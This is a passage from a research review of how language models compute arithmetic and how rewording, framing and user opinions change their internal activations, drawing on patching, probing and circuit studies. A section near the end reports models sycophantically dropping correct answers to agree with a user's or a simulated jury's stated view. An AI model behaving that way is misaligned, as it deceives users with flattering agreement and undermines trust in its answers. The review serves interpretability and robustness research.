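Patching earlier layers can separate the choice of operation from the final answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with short word problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is written step-by-step working). They generated 1,200 templates, many in closely matched pairs. In one pair, someone finds seashells on a beach and then either finds more or loses some to the tide.

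Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first identifies the operation and then calculates, which they call *abstract-then-compute*. In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens showed words for the operation, such as "plus" and "add", at the last position around layers 13 and 14. The operands appeared at layers 15 and 16, and MLP neurons began the calculation around layer 18. Two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters went through the same stages in later layers.

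To test this sequence, Cheng and colleagues copied the activation at the last position from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7.

| Layer patched | What the activation should contain | Answer that benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | The operation | 18 (11 + 7) |
| 15–16 | The operation and the source's numbers | Increasingly 8 (5 + 3) |
| 18 | Everything needed to calculate | 8 |

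The early patch can't have copied a finished answer, because neither problem's answer is 18. By layer 18, however, patching does copy the source problem's answer. Naganna and colleagues replaced only selected neurons, but most of their patch acts at layer 18 or later.

The operation could also come from a problem with no numbers. When Cheng and colleagues copied the activation from a word problem whose answer was x − y into one that required 5 + 3, the model became more likely to answer 2 than 8, even when the two stories were unrelated. Patches from algebraic multiplication and division problems also changed the answers to addition problems. So in English word problems, the signal for an operation is largely independent of the story and works with letters as well as numbers. The experiments don't show whether an equation or a Python program produces a compatible signal.

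Cheng and colleagues also tested the two skills separately on GSM8K. When the models didn't write out their steps, they were better at writing the right expression than at calculating its value. Writing out the steps raised accuracy on calculation by an average of 59 percentage points, but accuracy on writing expressions with letters by only 7. GSM8K problems need several steps, though, and on a benchmark with one operation per problem, even small models calculated well, often better than they wrote expressions. The neuron studies also use sums with a single operation, so interpreting those problems may be harder than calculating the answers. Failures on reworded GSM8K problems, which the next section examines, could come from either skill.

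### How the numbers reach the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, examined how the operands get to the position where the model calculates. They restricted how information moved between tokens while Llama 3 8B completed sums such as "A + B + C =". In the first 15 layers, no token could receive information about the numbers elsewhere in the prompt. In the next two layers, numbered 15 and 16, only the last token could receive information from the others. After that, the last token had to finish the calculation without further information from them.

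To impose the restriction in the first stage, the researchers replaced each token's activation with the average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps the general context, such as the fact that the prompt asks for a sum, but removes the specific values of the other numbers.

On sums of three numbers, the restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. Mamidanna and colleagues then tried the same restrictions on other forms. The table gives the addition prompt for each form and the proportion of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also got right.

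| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| The sum of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| `a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print` | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The full model solved over 99% of the word problems and programs, so their difficulty doesn't explain the collapse. The use of words doesn't explain it either, because the route works for "the sum of A and B". Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs further components to understand stories and code.

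These components may be needed more for moving numbers than for recognizing the operation. The averages come from prompts with the same wording, so they should preserve the information that John and Jane's cookies need adding. But in a normal run, the word "cookies" might pick up the 27 before it and later pass it on, and the restrictions prevent that. Cheng and colleagues also found that operands reach the last position around layers 15 and 16 in word problems. So operands may arrive there at a similar depth in equations and word problems, after taking different routes through the earlier tokens.

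The collapse shows that the route found on equations is not enough for word problems or code, but models may still use parts of it there. Nikankin and colleagues and Mamidanna and colleagues both found that one attention head in layer 16 copies the first operand and one in layer 15 copies the second. Switching off these two heads on word problems and code would show whether models also use them to copy operands there.

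### Separate regions and separate circuits

Equations and word problems also occupy different parts of activation space. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish arithmetic from general language. The arithmetic examples were equations in digits or words, and the language examples included questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifiers were 100% accurate at every layer after the token vectors. They always classified GSM8K word problems as language. The word problems also formed their own cluster, and Kisako and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate arithmetic region for each task format.

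Separate clusters like these don't rule out a shared mechanism. The classifiers also separated equations written in digits from the same equations written in words with 100% accuracy, yet the researchers' later work on circuits suggests that models calculate both in much the same way.

That work, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), covers five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, the researchers selected the 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed to matter most. They then ran a task with these connections intact and replaced the activations passing through all the others with activations from a prompt with a different answer. A score of 1 means the selected connections fully preserve the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means they preserve none of it.

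In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for equations in words scored 0.52 on equations in digits, compared with 0.58 for the digit equations' own circuit. The circuit for equations in digits scored 0.48 on equations in words, compared with 0.51 for the word equations' own circuit. But the circuit for equations in digits scored no more than 0.25 on three tests of grammar and vocabulary, where the circuits for those tests scored 0.79 or higher. Circuits also transferred poorly between identifying which part of an equation to calculate first and finding the main word of a phrase, even though both tasks involve finding structure.

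Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic largely use separate circuits, but a word problem and an equation could still share a circuit for addition. The language tasks tested skills such as matching a verb to its subject. A model could use the language circuits to read a story and the arithmetic circuit to add up its numbers.

### Is only the interpretation different?

If word problems use the same arithmetic as equations plus extra steps to interpret the story, the word-problem circuit should also work on equations, but the equation circuit should be incomplete for word problems. The scores from the 2026 study fit this prediction.

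| Circuit found on | Llama 3.1 8B, equations | Llama 3.1 8B, word problems | Qwen3 8B, equations | Qwen3 8B, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Writing equations out in words | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The word-problem circuit handles equations at least as well as the equation circuit does. The equation circuit loses about a third of the score on word problems in Llama and a fifth in Qwen. But the circuit for writing equations out in words, a task that involves no calculation, does about as well on word problems as the equation circuit, and better in Llama. The models may therefore reuse a general way of handling numbers across these tasks, not only the arithmetic.

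The word problems also came from a harder set based on GSM8K, on which Llama got only 11% right and Qwen 37%. A circuit that preserves the model's preference on these problems may therefore support a poor guess rather than a solution. Because the analysis treats each MLP block as a single unit, two circuits can share a block while relying on different neurons in it.

The neuron overlap that Naganna and colleagues found fills part of that gap for simple sums, and their removal test suggests that the shared neurons matter in all three formats. These findings and the equation route's failure on stories and code make it likely that Llama models interpret the formats differently, then use part of the same late calculation for all of them. The evidence is weaker for code than for word problems because neither Cheng and colleagues nor Kisako and colleagues tested code.

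## Where does the computation go wrong when a rewording changes the answer?

When a model solves a problem in one wording and fails in another, the error can arise at any stage between reading the text and choosing the reply. Suppose a model correctly answers 42 to the original marble problem but answers 32 after a rewording. There are four main explanations, and each predicts different experimental results. The model may misread the new sentence and never encode who has 15 more than whom. It may work out 42 but then fail to use that result, or override it, in a later layer. The circuit that solved the original may respond too weakly, so that 32 scores higher than 42. Or a different circuit may take over and make the mistake.

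| Cause | What a probe finds in the reworded version | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content never encoded | The content is missing or wrong | Copying the missing content from the original, even in early layers |
| Encoded but not read out | The right answer, although the reply is wrong | Removing or correcting the later component that overrides it |
| Shared circuit too weak | The right content, with a weaker signal in the shared components | Amplifying those components |
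| Different circuit | Possibly the right content | Switching off the second circuit, while switching off the original one has little effect |

Copying a late activation from the original wording can restore the right answer in all four cases, because that activation may already contain the finished answer. Few experiments go further. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier findings on paraphrase sensitivity as largely behavioural, meaning they concern replies rather than activations.

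### Changed names and number formats

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the source of such failures in *Fragile Reasoning*, using 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The reworded version had different names in 341 pairs and different number formats, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5", in the other 336. They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but not the reworded version. The last column of the table gives the GSM8K accuracy that Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) report in *Syntactic Blind Spots* for models of the same families and sizes.

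| Model | Flips, all pairs | Flips, names | Flips, number formats | Usual GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 84.5% |

Mistral's flip rates are hard to reconcile with its usual accuracy. A flip counts only if the original answer was correct, so 305 flips in 677 pairs mean that Mistral solved at least 45% of the originals. If it solved 48%, its usual rate, it failed the new version of more than nine in ten problems it had solved. The rate for number formats is even less plausible, since 212 flips in 336 pairs mean that it solved at least 63% of the originals. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) reports an accuracy of only 52.5% for a later version of Mistral-7B on 200 GSM8K problems.

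The selected problems may have been unusually easy, but Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on the originals. Scoring could also explain part of the discrepancy. If a problem uses "5 dollars" instead of "$5", a model may end its solution with "18 dollars" instead of "$18", and a program that removes the dollar sign but not the word would mark "18 dollars" wrong. The paper doesn't describe how its program extracted the answers. Llama's results have a smaller inconsistency, since its flip rates imply about 227 flips but the paper lists 222 for the repair experiments.

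### How the difference grows through the layers

Han and colleagues applied the logit lens to both versions at every layer and noted the first layer where the most likely token differed. They also measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, Δ_ℓ, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Their *Cascading Amplification Index* is the proportion of later steps at which this difference increases,

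CAI = (number of steps with Δ_{ℓ+1} > Δ_ℓ) / (L − ℓ₀),

where L is the number of layers and ℓ₀ is the first layer where the top tokens differ. For example, if the top tokens first differ at layer 20 of 28 and the divergence increases in four of the remaining eight steps, the index is 0.5.

| Model | First difference: flips / other pairs | Index: flips / stable pairs | AUC, first difference | AUC, index |
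|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 / 11.6 | 0.616 / 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0 / 14.7 | 0.548 / 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 / 19.5 | 0.500 / 0.472 | 0.605 | 0.560 |

On average, flipped pairs diverge about two layers earlier than unflipped pairs and have a higher index, but neither measure predicts individual flips well. The index is the share of steps at which the divergence grew, and it ignores the size of each change. Qwen's flips average 0.500, so the divergence grew at only half the steps, too few to call a cascade. Some of the reported effect sizes are also inconsistent with these AUCs. Llama's effect size for the first difference, 0.451, would normally correspond to an AUC of about 0.73.

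The type of rewording may explain part of the relationship between early divergence and flipped answers. In Mistral, number formats account for about 70% of the flipped pairs but a third of the stable ones. If a format change such as "5 dollars" affects the activations earlier than a new name does, flipped pairs will diverge earlier on average even if early divergence is unrelated to the error. Comparing flipped and stable pairs within each type of rewording would remove this problem.

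### One position in a long solution

The models wrote out a solution before giving a final answer, but Han and colleagues focus on the position of the answer token, when the error may already be in the text. If a model has written "27 + 15 = 32", its activations just before the final answer will differ from those in the correct run because the two solutions differ. The comparison can't show why the addition failed, or whether the model misread the problem several sentences earlier. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording may have effects at earlier steps. Finding them would require comparing the two runs at the first step where the reasoning differs.

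Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty when the model ranks the options directly instead of writing a solution. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve cases of this kind from ARC-Challenge in which a small edit to the question alone, such as a doubled space or a typo, turned a right answer into a wrong one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Patching and repair

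Han and colleagues then tried to repair 60 flipped answers in each model. One layer at a time, they copied activations from the original run into the reworded one at the positions where the two versions differed. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those of the other two models spread across many layers.

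The zero for Qwen is surprising, because copying the activations at every changed position in an early layer should almost recreate the original prompt and so repair most failures in any model. The patch may have covered fewer positions than the published formula implies, or the positions may not have matched. For example, the currency comes before the number in "$5" but after it in "5 dollars", so a patch that matches tokens by position may overwrite the activation for "5" with the one for "$".

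Switching off the MLP block in a single layer restored the right answer in 29 of Qwen's 60 cases, which also conflicts with the idea that Qwen's failures have no single location. But the researchers tried all 28 layers, so each failure had 28 chances to recover, and they don't report how often an unrelated disturbance would restore the right answer.

Targeted repairs had modest effects. Adding the average difference between original and reworded activations corrected 12.2% of flips in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Fine-tuning a few selected layers corrected 11.3%, 7.2% and 4.9%. Han and colleagues argue that this ranking of the models by repair rate confirms their classification of failures as localised, entangled or distributed. But each category contains only one model, and they didn't compare the repairs with adding random vectors or fine-tuning other layers.

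### Five ways to ask for a count

The error is easier to locate in a simpler task. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. Even with spaces, a probe could read the count from the last position at every layer after the token vectors. Its R² was above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and 0.93 at the last layer, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average.

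This probe may partly have measured prompt length. Venkatesh used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words and the same instruction, so each extra repetition also made the prompt longer. Varying the instruction's length independently of the count would show whether the probe measures the count itself.

The logit lens shows the final switch from 10 to 14 in the MLP block of layer 26, out of 28. Replacing that block's output with its average on lists of different words moved the answers towards the correct count. The model then counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly, but it still answered 11 for the list of ten. The block therefore contributes to the error but isn't its only cause.

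Venkatesh also tested five phrasings of the instruction on the list of ten. The table shows the number that the logit lens ranked highest before and after layer 26.

| Phrasing | Entering layer 26 | After layer 26 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For both the original and "how many" phrasings, 10 is the top number going into layer 26, yet only one phrasing leads to the right answer. Two activations can have the same top number and still differ. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) gives a similar example from GPT-2, in which final-layer activations looked alike in two contexts but swapping them changed the predicted words.

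The effect of the layer 26 block may differ only in degree between the original phrasing and the "how many" version. The block raises the score of 14 relative to 10 by 1.75 in the original and by 1.06 in the "how many" version. If 10 led by 1.5 in both cases before the block, 14 would end up ahead in the original and 10 in the "how many" version, even though the block favours 14 both times. In the version with commas, the block favours 10 by 4.13.

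Layer 26 doesn't explain the other wrong answers. In the "list first" and "simple" phrasings, 8 is already the leading answer before that layer, and in the "tally" phrasing a later layer corrects it. Venkatesh didn't train probes on these phrasings, so it is unclear whether the model had encoded the right count in them. Each phrasing also appeared in only one prompt.

### Placeholders in causal questions

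Yu's *Vernier* is about questions whose variable names have been replaced with placeholders. One question from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning, says that a husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. The alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. Is it less likely to ring than to stay silent? The probability of ringing is

0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645,

so the answer is no. In the other version, "husband" becomes X₂ and "alarm" becomes X₃, which leaves the calculation unchanged.

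On 200 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.5% with names and 54.5% with placeholders. But on 1,000 questions, the scores were 55.3% and 53.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four models Yu tested. Guessing gives about 50%, so there is little successful reasoning for the placeholders to disrupt.

The differences are much larger on CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks of everyday cause and effect. With placeholders, Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRASS fell from 84.5% to 50.5%. Zhenyu Yu and Shuigeng Zhou introduced this kind of renaming in *Caliper* (2026), which reports drops of 29.6 percentage points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE for nine frontier models from 2024 to 2026. But the versions with placeholders may not be equivalent to the originals, because replacing a word with X₁ can remove content that the answer requires. For example, whether touching something burns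 your hand depends on whether it is a fire or a pillow.

Yu argues that the models retain the relevant content after renaming but read it out incorrectly. Part of the evidence is a probe trained on the original questions to identify the type of variable name. It was right on 48% of the placeholder versions in Qwen2.5-7B, and on 69.5% after the model was fine-tuned on both versions. But the probe identifies the story rather than the answer, and words still in the prompt, such as "ringing", reveal the story. The fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the original questions from 62.5% to 86.8%, so it probably taught the model to solve them better, not just to read out answers it already had.

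Yu also copied the last-position activation from the original question into the placeholder version, about 80% of the way through the layers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, and its new answers matched its answers to the original questions 97% of the time. But an activation from a randomly chosen question made the model give that question's answer 93% of the time, so the patch mostly transfers a yes-or-no answer the model has already computed.

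A patch at the last layer should reproduce the original answer, so *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves that layer out of a similar experiment. But in Yu's results for Qwen2.5-7B, patching that layer reproduced the answer only 63.5% of the time, which suggests a technical problem with the patch. Yu also tried to correct the activations with one fixed rule for all questions, but this mostly failed on the causal benchmarks. So there seems to be no simple, constant shift between names and placeholders, though this doesn't establish that the placeholder version contains the right answer.

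*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can encode the correct answer without giving it. Ding and Zhang gave eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that carried this information nearly eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for opposite questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing the value along that direction didn't reliably change the answer, and they didn't compare rewordings of the same question.

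### Sentence structure

Williamson and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar sentence structure makes models apply the wrong solution method. They used a theory of human sentence processing to score the structure of questions from four mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, all five models they tested failed more often on questions with higher scores. The questions Llama solved had an average score of 23.5, compared with 28.1 for those it failed.

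Most of this score is the number of content words. For example, "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five, which add 5 to its score, while having "12" between the verb and its object adds only 0.2. Longer problems also tend to need more steps, so the scores can't separate the difficulty of the sentence from the difficulty of the mathematics.

The researchers also matched each failed question with a solved one of similar structure and had a language model rewrite the failed question in the solved one's style. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.3 to 11.7 percentage points. The models solved 13 to 32% of the questions they had previously failed.

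Any paraphrase would probably have produced some of these gains. The researchers rewrote only questions that had been answered incorrectly, so accuracy could rise but not fall, and earlier studies found that paraphrasing often changes answers from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Rewriting the same questions without simplifying them would show how much the structure matters. The researchers manually checked the meaning of only ten pairs, all chosen from successful repairs.

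Williamson and colleagues didn't examine activations, so their results fit any of the four causes. Active and passive versions of a sentence could help distinguish the causes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an exploratory test on OLMo-2-13B in which the position where patching works moves from the sentence's subject in early layers to the last token in late ones. Correcting the subject's activation in an early layer should repair the answer if the model represents a passive sentence's meaning incorrectly, but should have little effect if the model represents the meaning correctly and fails later.

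### Which causes have direct evidence

The evidence is strongest for cases where a model encodes information but doesn't use it in its answer. In the counting task, the count seems to be readable inside the model even while it answers 14, and a block that favours 14 with spaces favours the correct answer with commas. But the causal evidence for this format change comes from one small model and a very artificial task.

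Some direct evidence also suggests that a shared circuit responds too weakly to some wordings. As described earlier, amplifying the heads whose output names the task corrected some failed prompts, although the experiment lacked a control with an unrelated task. Transferring arithmetic neurons from code to equations gave results that also fit this explanation, but the transfer may only have copied the answer.

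Most evidence for missing content comes from damaged text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos in GSM8K problems turned right answers into wrong ones 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. A typo may make a number impossible to recover from the text, so we can learn little from these failures about rewordings that preserve every quantity.

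None of these studies directly shows that a model switches to a different circuit after a rewording. Low recovery from patching isn't enough to show this, because a faulty patch also gives low recovery. Researchers would have to identify the components behind the wrong answer, show that they matter much less in the original version, and test whether disabling them restores the right answer.

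## What does a change of framing alter inside the model?

Unlike a paraphrase, a new framing shifts a question's emphasis, which can be enough to reverse people's decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
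|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

On average, 200 people survive under every option, so many researchers treat the reversal as an error. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that it need not be one, because listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of frame. For example, people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full and half full if it used to be empty. The two disease problems also differ slightly in what they state, since "200 people will be saved" leaves open whether any of the others survive.

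Language models learn from text whose writers chose how to frame things, so they may learn to pick up clues from the framing. Their activations may differ between two framings because the wording contains a hint, or just because each framing needs a different reply. Neither is a fault, but it is a fault if a model contradicts itself, for example by naming 42 as the right answer in one framing and the wrong answer in the other.

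Models also respond to whether a choice is worded in terms of gains or losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models chose a safe option over a risky one under each wording, after letting them read up to a set number of information cards. The cards narrowed the gap between wordings in most models, but rarely to within the researchers' threshold of 10 percentage points. In two models the gap was larger when more cards were allowed. The study measured only choices, so it can't show where in the models the wording takes effect.

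### Asking for the right or the wrong options

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, examined activations under two framings of multiple-choice questions. They instructed the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options in one framing, and the wrong options in the other. They used 4,607 English questions from MMLU and 1,015 questions from a Chinese medical exam.

1. They added a new token to the end of every prompt. It had no meaning of its own because the model had never seen it in training, but attention heads could still gather information from the prompt at its position.
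2. They used 50 other questions to find the layers where this token's activations differed most between the framings. In Qwen2.5-7B the two groups overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in the middle and moved closer together again towards the end. Gao and colleagues chose layers 11–20 in Qwen and 21–40 in GLM-4-9B.
3. They ran each test question in both framings, then ran it again with the token's activations in those layers exchanged between the two prompts.
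4. They let the model write out its solution and scored the result. Each framing came in two wordings, and a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in both.

The table shows percentages before and after the exchange. Agreement is the number of questions answered correctly in both framings divided by the number answered correctly in at least one. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

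| Model and questions | Asked for right options | Asked for wrong options | Agreement | Correct in one framing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 | 18.3 → 17.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 | 18.6 → 16.0 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 | 21.1 → 17.3 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 | 17.8 → 14.9 |

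Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Gao and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, and the smallest gain amounts to about nine questions.

The researchers also ran several controls. Shuffling the framing labels removed most of the separation between the two groups of activations. Adding the new token without exchanging its activations barely affected which option letter the models ranked first. Exchanging the activations of the last ordinary token changed the replies less than exchanging those of the new token. On a scale where 1 means no change, the median similarity to the unmodified reply was 0.98 for the last ordinary token and 0.88 for the new one. Inserting zeros or a random activation changed the replies more, with medians of 0.66 and 0.62 respectively. But the researchers scored these replacements only on similarity, so we don't know whether a random activation would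 also have raised accuracy.

### Do the exchanged activations cause the inconsistency?

If the activations determined which questions the model got right in each framing, exchanging them should exchange the results. Qwen's score on the medical questions would fall from 77.1% towards 74.4% in one framing and rise towards 77.1% in the other. Instead, in every row of the table, both scores after the exchange are higher than the better score before it. The models also still got 15 to 18% of questions right in only one framing, so most of the inconsistency remained.

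The exchange may work by combining two attempts at the same question. The model has both the original prompt and an activation formed while reading the question under the other instruction. On the medical questions, voting across the two framings without any exchange did about as well as the exchange or better (80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM), although it used four runs instead of two. Voting across the exchanged runs raised these figures only to 81.6% and 79.5%.

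The exchange may also affect the models' written replies more than the knowledge stored in them. When Gao and colleagues ranked the four option letters directly, using a different prompt, Qwen answered 87% of the medical questions correctly, about 10 points above its score for written solutions. Some replies seem to be missing from the scores. Qwen scored 70.97% on a mathematics subject with 100 questions, which is impossible if all 100 counted. Its scores before and after the exchange fit 66 correct out of 93 and 66 out of 95, so they may not cover the same questions.

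In GLM, which has 40 layers, the exchange extends to the last layer, so the first token of the reply comes entirely from the run with the other framing. The study doesn't include an exchange between two wordings of the same framing, which would test whether the gains depend on framing at all.

A further experiment suggests the framing difference isn't a simple switch between choosing right and wrong options. Gao and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for the two instructions and added it to or subtracted it from one layer at a time. If it were a switch, shifting the activations strongly towards "wrong" should bring accuracy close to 0. In layers 15 and 16 of Qwen, accuracy fell to 22–26%, about the level of guessing, whether they added or subtracted it. In layers 1–9 and 20–26, accuracy stayed above 80% either way.

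The study shows that the two framings produce different activations at the added token and that replacing these activations affects the reply. It doesn't show that they cause the models' inconsistent answers. The difference in activations is unsurprising, because the prompts contain different instructions and call for different outputs. The two models have only 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

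### What kind of change does an instruction make?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how a model's activations change when the prompt changes. They gave a model the same texts with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". These questions are not equivalent, but the method also applies to paraphrases. For each layer, they looked for one rule that, for every text, turns the last-position activation x under the first question into the activation under the second. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before.

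| Rule | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Shifts all activations by the same vector |
| Rotation and scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Rotates, mirrors or resizes the whole set |
| Separate scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each rotated coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine map | b + (x − a)M | Mixes coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear map | b + g(x − a) | Allows curves, using a small neural network |

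If X_A and X_B are tables of activations under the two questions, the score of a rule f on texts not used to fit it is

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖².

A rule scores 1 if it predicts the new activations perfectly and 0 if it leaves the activations unchanged. Translation accounted for the largest share of the change in all groups of prompts, and affine mixing for the second largest. The change was tiny in early layers and grew with depth.

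A rule can score highly and still get the content wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier example with invented activations, a change of prompt moves (1, 5) to (−1, −5) and (−1, 5) to (1, −5), which reverses the content coordinate. The best translation, (0, −10), predicts (1, −5) and (−1, −5). Its R² is 1 − 8/208, or 0.96, yet it gives the wrong answer both times. Flipping the sign of the content coordinate as well would make the prediction exact.

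The experiments with real models show a similar difference. Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the predicted activation into a run with the first question and let the model continue. In one vision-language model, the first question was "What is the capital of France?" and the second asked how many people were in a picture. With the translated activation, the model replied "two" for nearly every published example, which was a number but usually not the correct one. With rotation and scaling, its replies varied with the picture and matched those produced by the second question's actual activation in five of seven examples. Across models, each step from translation to a more flexible rule brought replies closer to those for the second question.

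To test paraphrases, the researchers fitted the rules to three rewordings of the second question and scored them on activations for the original wording. In Llama 3 8B, with questions about emotion, the scores almost matched those of rules fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with questions about artistic style, they came close mainly in the deeper layers. The effect of an instruction therefore seems to depend less on its exact wording in later layers. But all the rewordings call for the same kind of reply, which could also make late activations similar, and rules may score highly despite errors in content. The test covers only two models, with one set of questions each.

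### When the user states an opinion

A user's opinion changes more than the framing, because it adds a claim to the prompt. But the correct answer stays the same, so a model that abandons it to agree with the user makes a mistake. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

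The researchers copied the last-position activation from the plain question into the version with the opinion, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied it into a version without an opinion in which two options had swapped letters, moving the correct answer from D to B. Copying began to restore the right answer in the version with the opinion around layer 12, but changed the reply in the swapped version only from layer 17 onwards. The opinion thus reaches the last position several layers before the model selects a letter.

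The earlier paper *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copied activations between the two prompts in both directions, at the single layer where the prompts differed most. But copying at a late layer may only transfer an answer the model has already reached. Chen and colleagues found individual attention heads in layers 0–16 that carry the opinion. Switching off a few of them removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and had little effect on answers to plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

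The researchers then varied how the user expressed the opinion and compared each early head's effect with its effect in the original version.

| How the user objects | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Proposes another option after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
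| Asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

Two random sets of ten from these 544 heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. The description is the most informative case, because the model can't match it to an option by copying words. So the same heads seem to process an opinion in several forms, which is evidence of a shared mechanism. Switching off the original ten heads in each of the other versions would test this more directly. "Are you sure?" involves a partly different set of heads, and probes suggest that some of them suppress the model's first answer.

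A model's response to a claim also depends on who the prompt presents as its source. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave in to a user's direct assertion on 44% of 400 questions, but to a jury of peers on 98 to 99.8% across three versions of the jury prompt. Making the user's assertion as long as the jury's messages barely changed its effect, so length doesn't explain the difference. A probe trained on prompts without pressure recovered the right answer from the last layer 36% of the time after a user's assertion, but at most 1.5% of the time in the three jury versions, compared with 25% for guessing. The last layer mostly reflects the reply the model is about to give, so the right answer may still have been present in earlier layers.

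### Values, time and vivid detail

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, which often have no correct answer, to stress different values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid detail. The table shows how often three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their decision after each kind of rewrite, with the rate for ordinary paraphrases in brackets.

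| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
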